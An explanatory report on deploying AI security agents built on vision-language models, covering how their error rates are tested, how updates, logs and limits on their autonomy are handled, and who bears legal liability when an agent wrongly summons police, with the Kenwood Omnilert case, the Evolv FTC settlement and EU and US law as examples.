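The evidence that warnings prevent thefts will probably be the weakest, because the company encounters too few thieves to measure the effect in a reasonable time. It can measure how long trespassers stay, but a teenager's reaction to a loudspeaker is poor evidence of how a professional car thief would react. The $500 that a warning supposedly saves therefore remains partly a guess. If the true figure were $250, the limit would fall to about four or five needless warnings a month, and the case would fail on the same test results.

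If the agent misses two of the 93 climbs, both in heavy rain, the first part of the claim has failed. Approving the agent for dry nights only could be sensible, but the remaining climbs would not be a fair test of that restriction, because the site would have chosen it after seeing the results. The site would need a new set of climbs on dry nights, a reliable way to detect rain and an operator who takes over when it starts. Before the tests begin, people should write down the evidence that would defeat a claim, because two misses are easy to explain away afterwards.

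### Updates and changed cameras

An assurance case applies to the system the site tested. Dharma reports that the supplier in the airport example, Smiths Detection, said it would work with customers on software versions and updates to keep the system within its approved scope. An agent that relies on a VLM in the cloud is harder to control, because the supplier can replace the model overnight. The contract should therefore let the site keep the tested version until it has checked the next one. Changes to a prompt or a threshold need the same check.

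The easiest way to compare the new version with the old one is to run both on the same clips and look at those where the results differ. For example, the new version might miss 12 intrusions that the old one caught, but catch 3 that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4 percent of the time, so the new version is probably worse. If a new version passes this test, the site can repeat the attacks that worked before and run the new version silently for a few weeks before letting it play warnings.

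A moved or replaced camera needs new staged climbs, because old clips can't reveal blind spots in its new view. A new lamp, a grown hedge or a row of taller vans can also create blind spots without anyone touching the system, and regular staged climbs help catch these changes. Two climbs a month for a year with no misses support a claim of at least about 88 percent recall, provided conditions stayed similar all year.

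### Logs and triggers for withdrawing autonomy

To investigate a failure, the site needs a log with the original video and the versions of the model, prompt, threshold and code in use at the time. The log should also record the VLM's answers, the action taken and when a human first became involved. It has to cover closed alarms too.

Some events, such as an injury, an action outside the agent's permissions or an alert that never reached an operator, should immediately end its permission to act alone. For gradual changes, the site can set limits based on its own counts. If the agent plays an average of six needless warnings a month, and they occur independently, it will play 12 or more in about one month in 50. A site that withdraws permission at 12 would then do so needlessly about once every four years at one lot, but a company with 50 similar lots would do so about once a month.

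A sudden drop in warnings matters as much as a rise. At the same average, a month without any warnings should happen by chance less than once every 30 years. More likely explanations are a dead loudspeaker, a dirty lens or an update that made the model dismiss everything.

When a limit is reached, the software should send the next alarm to an operator without waiting for a meeting about the cause. Restoring the agent's permission to act alone can take longer, because the site first has to find the fault and repeat any tests whose results may be wrong because of it.

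## Who is responsible when an agent acts wrongly

After an agent wrongly calls the police, withdrawing its permission to act alone may prevent another wrongful call, but someone still has to answer for the first. Several organisations have usually played a part in the mistake, and the person the police stopped may have no contract with any of them.

### One wrongful police call, six parties

Suppose the salesman returns to the car lot at 2 a.m. for his keys, holding a phone. The VLM reports a man with a knife, an operator at the monitoring centre approves a police call, and officers force him to the ground at gunpoint.

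| Party | What it controlled | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The VLM's training and updates, and warnings about its weaknesses | Version history, test results, documentation sent to customers |
| Product vendor | The prompt, the threshold and what the operator saw on screen | Settings in use that night, the VLM's answers, sales claims |
| Installer | The camera's position, the lighting and the connections | Site survey, test pictures, maintenance log |
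| Monitoring centre | The review and the wording of the call | The clip, the times of opening and approval, a recording of the call |
| Site owner | The response procedure, staff training and the list of people allowed in | The written procedure, attendance lists, emails about earlier false alarms |
| Police | Whether to come and how to approach him | Dispatch log, radio recordings, body-camera video |

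An investigator can ask, for each party, whether the salesman would have got home unharmed if that party had done its job properly. With a closer camera, the phone might have been large enough in the image for the VLM to recognise. The operator might have recognised it by watching the clip for a minute instead of four seconds. The answer will often be yes for several parties, so courts also ask whether each one took reasonable care and could have foreseen the harm. If the model supplier warned against using its model to identify small objects and the vendor ignored the warning, the supplier has a fairly good defence but the vendor does not.

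One organisation can have several of these roles. Omnilert and ZeroEyes both sell software and review its alerts, so neither can easily blame a separate monitoring centre for a bad review.

Different parties hold the records and may not keep them long enough. The Monitoring Association's draft standard requires monitoring centres to keep theirs for 12 months. The Kenwood students sued almost 13 months after the police detained them, so a centre that deleted its records after a year would have had none left. American companies must preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, and after Kenwood everyone involved could expect one. But in the salesman's case, the companies might have no reason to expect a lawsuit until his lawyer writes in the second year, after the clip has been deleted.

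Who is at fault can depend on exact times. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that the safety department cancelled the alert after the police search. According to the school district's own timeline, the cancellation came 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. If the CBS version were right, nobody could blame the principal or the police for missing a cancellation. The district's version is more credible because it is more damaging to the district, and Omnilert's log should be able to confirm it.

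### What the Kenwood students allege

The four students sued on 17 November 2026 in Baltimore County Circuit Court. According to International Business Times UK, the defendants include Omnilert, the county, its board of education, the principal, the district's head of school safety and police officers. The head of safety was one of the three people who cancelled the alert, so the case against him presumably concerns the district's procedures more than his judgement that evening.

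The students allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment, negligence and gross negligence. Their lawyer also named products liability in WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. The students want compensatory and punitive damages, and an order that stops the use of Omnilert until the district improves its training and procedures.

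| Defendants | Main allegations | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert | It sold a system prone to false alerts and passed this one on | It apologised for what the students went through, said its alert had worked as intended and promised to respond in court |
| School system and officials | The principal did not acknowledge the cancellation and sent the school officer a screenshot; procedures and training were inadequate | No comment on the lawsuit |
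| Police | Officers detained and searched four students without cause, and had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns | No comment on the lawsuit |

In 2025 the police told The Baltimore Banner that officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". A school spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff. Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, wrote that the safety department had itself followed protocol by not contacting the police. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

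Each legal theory requires different proof. False arrest and imprisonment depend mainly on whether the officers had a lawful reason to detain the students. That depends on what the officers knew, so a cancellation in a colleague's inbox may not make the detention unlawful. Simpson (2026) reports in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* that the responding officers had not seen the cancellation. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, which could include the way the district organised its alerts even if everyone acted in good faith. Gross negligence requires much worse conduct than an ordinary mistake.

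Constitutional claims are harder to win against Omnilert than against the police because the Constitution mainly limits governments. A products liability claim would be a better way to sue the company. The students would have to show that the product's defective design or inadequate warnings caused their injuries.

Omnilert's best defence is that trained staff cancelled the alert and the principal then started a new chain of events outside the company's system. The students can answer that it was foreseeable that someone would act on an old picture. The inspector general's finding that the cancellation was easy to overlook helps the students, because it concerns the design of the alerts as well as the principal's attention. A jury could reasonably blame both Omnilert and the principal.

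The students also cite messages in which the principal and the school officer joked about the mistake. According to International Business Times UK, one of the principal's replies began "Bwahahaha". The messages may influence a jury's view of punitive damages, but they came after the detention, so they can't have caused it.

Missed detections can also lead to lawsuits. In May 2026, a student injured at Antioch High School sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained its system there. According to Matthews, the student argues that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system. Omnilert says the gun was never in view of a camera running its software. If so, the records of who chose which cameras would run it could matter more than any test of the model.

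### The Evolv settlement

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Evolv for deceptive advertising of its walk-through scanners, which screen people entering schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50 percent. Evolv had in effect advertised both high recall and few false alarms, but the scanner achieved at most one of these at each setting.

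The digital rights group EFF quotes the complaint as calling the difference between Evolv's "weapons detection" and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction". The scanners detect only metal, and harmless metal objects can set them off.

A second charge concerned a test report by a sports security centre, which Evolv had advertised as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the complaint alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report.

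Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a court approved the order on 5 December 2024. Under the order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs, testing or its use of AI only if the claims aren't misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. Qualified people must have gathered that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Evolv must also keep customer complaints and copies of its advertisements.

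The order let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after their first ones went into use. Those schools presumably had a better chance to see how the scanners worked. Schools that cancelled owed no future fees but got no refund of past ones.

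The commissioners disagreed about even this limited remedy. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the complaint but argued that the law the FTC used gave it no power to rewrite contracts. Ferguson replied that the order only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts it had won by deception, though he placed the order "on the very edge" of the agency's authority.

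The order binds only Evolv, but the ban on deceptive advertising behind it applies to other American vendors too. A company that advertises 90 percent fewer false alerts or $125,000 in savings is making the same kinds of claim and should be able to show buyers the evidence. The settlement is less useful to people a system has harmed, since it paid them nothing. Undark reports that the victim of the stabbing in Utica, New York, separately sued Evolv, the city, the school district and a contractor.

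### What a SAFETY Act designation covers

The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology in the United States. For a designated product, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sets a maximum liability for claims by third parties, and the seller must carry insurance for that amount. The seller is also immune from punitive damages. According to DHS, a designation normally lasts five years, but a product that a customer starts using in that period stays protected for as long as it is in use.

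The protection applies only to claims connected with an "Act of Terrorism", and the Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether an event was one. The law doesn't require a political motive, so the Secretary could decide that a school shooting qualifies. A wrongful police call about a bag of crisps almost certainly wouldn't qualify. Omnilert received its designation on 21 March 2025, according to DHS's *Approved Technologies*, but the designation is unlikely to cap the damages the Kenwood students could win.

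DHS's *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations* lists ZeroEyes' software from 3 March 2022 to 28 February 2025, a temporary status for products that still need more evidence of effectiveness. In Security Systems News' *ZeroEyes achieves full SAFETY Act Designation*, the company says it has since obtained full designation, with protection for all its customers until mid-2029. The date fits the usual five-year term, but the claim comes from the company, so a buyer should ask for the matching DHS entry.

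ZeroEyes also describes the protection too broadly. Its *Certifications & Designations* says that the Act "protects against the legal liability of a mass shooting". Co-founder Alaimo was more accurate in Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers*, where he limited the protection to acts related to terrorism and gave the example of a school shooting "that is a terrorist incident". A school that relied on the broader description could buy too little insurance.

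A buyer can't learn from a DHS designation how often a product errs. DHS requires evidence of effectiveness from operational tests or earlier use, but its public entries for Omnilert and ZeroEyes give no recall or false-alarm rate.

### Prohibited, high-risk or neither in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits some uses of AI, imposes strict duties on uses classed as high-risk, and imposes few on most others. The category depends largely on the system's intended purpose, including what the supplier says in its instructions and advertising. The table applies the Act to things a security agent might do.

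| What the agent does | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Reports that a person is climbing a fence | Usually neither prohibited nor high-risk |
| Compares visitors' faces with a list of banned people | High-risk |
| Does the same live in a public place for the police | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions such as an imminent threat to life |
| Infers emotions or intentions from someone's face, voice or way of moving | High-risk; inferring emotions at work or in education is prohibited except for medical or safety reasons |
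| Predicts that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality | Prohibited |
| Dispatches the police or sets priorities among emergency responses | High-risk |
| Monitors and evaluates employees' performance | High-risk |

Whether an agent is high-risk can also depend on the site it guards. The Act lists safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, as high-risk. According to its explanatory text, these include systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. An agent guarding a power station's fence might therefore be high-risk, while the same agent at a car lot is not. School gun detection is not listed as such, because the entry on monitoring students' behaviour covers only cheating and other prohibited conduct during tests.

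The prohibitions above have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in the table, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

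Once the duties apply, the supplier of a high-risk agent must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The site that uses the agent must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, a minimum that would be too short for a dispute like Kenwood.

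The rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing them with a database, is stricter. Under Article 14, a site may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate. If a shop's agent recognises a banned customer and reports a gun in his hand, two people must confirm who he is, but the rule does not require them to confirm the gun.

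### Agents that identify nobody

Many vendors stress that their software recognises objects and behaviour, not faces. The car lot's agent works this way, and the Act's strictest duties do not apply to it in its basic form. It does not compare people with a database, so it needs no two-person check, even though a mistake can send armed police to the salesman.

An agent is less certain to fall outside these rules if it interprets behaviour. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which can include behavioural characteristics such as a way of walking. The explanatory text excludes the mere detection of obvious gestures and movements, unless the system uses them to infer emotions. The output "A person is climbing the fence" therefore falls outside the definition, but "A person is planning to steal a car" may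 well fall within it if the VLM concludes this from how he walks and looks around. Remarks like Gemini's in the doorbell experiment, that people were "casing the property", could also bring an agent within the definition.

A customer can become an agent's legal provider by changing its prompt. Under Article 25, a site that changes the purpose of an agent that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties that normally fall on the supplier. If a manager at a car dealership adds "tell me if anyone looks as if they intend to steal" to a prompt, the dealership could take on documentation and testing obligations that it has no means of meeting. Vendors who advertise that customers can describe any threat in words should warn them about this or block such prompts.

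An agent that only phones in an alarm to the police probably doesn't fall into the high-risk category for emergency dispatch, because the police still decide whether to come. That category would be much harder to avoid if a police control room used the agent's threat level to set the priority of its response.

Speaker warnings are subject to a lighter duty. Suppliers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. It probably isn't obvious when a synthetic voice comments on a man's red cap and varies its pitch to sound human. Systems that the law authorises to detect or prevent crime are exempt, but it is unclear whether a private lot's loudspeaker qualifies.

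### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers data about any identifiable person, even if the agent itself identifies no one. The salesman's colleagues could identify him from the clip, so the site needs a legal basis for filming, must inform people about it and may keep the video only as long as necessary. Large-scale monitoring of public areas also requires a written risk assessment.

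Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A warning played over a loudspeaker is unlikely to have such effects. If the agent calls the police, the site's operator could argue that the officers make the decision that matters. But in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that calculates credit scores itself makes an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the scores. By analogy, an agent's report of an armed man could count as a decision if the police rely heavily on it, though no ruling on security agents has settled this.

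The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. None of these exceptions applies to a stranger on a fence, so the practical answer is to have a person approve the call. However, European data protection authorities say in their guidelines on Article 22 that this person must have real influence on the result. An operator who approves every alarm within two seconds would probably not satisfy them.

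### The new Product Liability Directive

The salesman may be able to recover his medical bills under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving negligence. Neither the AI Act nor a fine under the GDPR covers those bills. The directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

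The salesman would have to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the salesman's claim is plausible, and they can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. They can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove and he shows that it is likely. These rules matter for a VLM because an outsider has little chance of showing why it mistook a phone for a knife.

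The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not fear or humiliation alone. A case like Kenwood would therefore depend on a diagnosis. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that they have flashbacks, nightmares and anxiety, which might support a diagnosis. The directive also excludes property used only for professional purposes, so the car lot could not claim under it for cars stolen because the agent missed a thief.

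Missed detections are covered in principle, because when a product is meant to prevent damage, a court assessing whether it is defective must consider any failure to do so. That would help someone shot after a gun detector failed to raise an alarm, but they would still have to show that an alarm could have prevented the injury. This would be difficult in a shooting like the one at Antioch, where ten shots were fired in 17 seconds.

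A manufacturer owes the victim no less when someone else, such as a careless operator, also contributed to the harm, and it can't exclude its liability to the victim by contract. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so a commercial model supplier may share responsibility with the vendor. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a vendor that builds a model supplied this way into its product remains responsible for the whole product. National law still governs most claims against a site that used a sound product badly.

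### Vendor, operator or both

The best argument for making the vendor pay is that it knows the most about the agent. It chooses the model, designs the alert and can learn from mistakes at thousands of sites, while a single site would need years to measure how often the agent errs. The vendor can also spread the cost of rare accidents across its customers. If the four Kenwood students each won a hypothetical $500,000, the total would exceed three years of Baltimore County's $560,000 annual allocation for Omnilert's monitoring, but each customer's share would be small if the company divided it among all of them.

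Vendors can reply that they don't control what happens after an alert. Omnilert did not choose to put the principal on the list of recipients or decide how officers would approach four teenagers. A vendor that had to pay for every customer's mistakes would raise its prices for careful customers too, and careless ones would have less reason to improve.

The argument for making the operator pay, meaning the site and its monitoring centre, is that they decide which responses to connect to the agent, train the staff and know who is allowed on the premises. But a car dealer can't inspect a vision-language model, and monitoring staff with 20 seconds to judge a clip will rely on what the software reports. If the vendor faces no liability, it can advertise its agent as autonomous and leave its customers to pay for the errors.

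Liability also affects where a vendor sets the threshold. Under the cost rule, an agent should act when the probability of a threat exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the cost of a needless action and M the loss that a justified one averts. Suppose the vendor pays a share a of the first and a share b of the second. The threshold that is cheapest for the vendor is then

a × F / (a × F + b × M)

Using the car lot's figures of $20,000 for a false alarm and $50,000 for a miss, the right threshold for calling the police is 29 percent. A vendor that pays for all the misses but only a tenth of the harm from false alarms would prefer 4 percent, and would call the police far too often. One that pays for all the false alarms but only a tenth of the misses would prefer 80 percent. If the vendor pays the same share of both, whether half or all, the shares cancel out and it prefers 29 percent. A law that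 makes vendors liable for missed guns but not for wrongful detentions would therefore encourage more alerts like the one at Kenwood.

This favours shared liability, with each party paying for what it controlled and the vendor bearing similar shares of both kinds of error. The main objection is that the parties would all blame one another. The salesman would have to sue six organisations, each with its own lawyers and a log that the others can't see. Joint and several liability partly solves this by letting him collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, which then has to recover the others' shares. This can be unfair to a wealthy party that was only slightly to blame, for instance if the monitoring centre has gone bankrupt and can't pay its share. But it is still better than leaving the loss with the salesman, who had no control over the system.

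The companies can settle much of this in a contract before an accident. The contract can state who pays for a wrong threshold, a badly placed camera or a hurried review, and require each party to insure its share. It can also require everyone to keep the original video and logs until the time limit for claims has passed, generally three years in Maryland.
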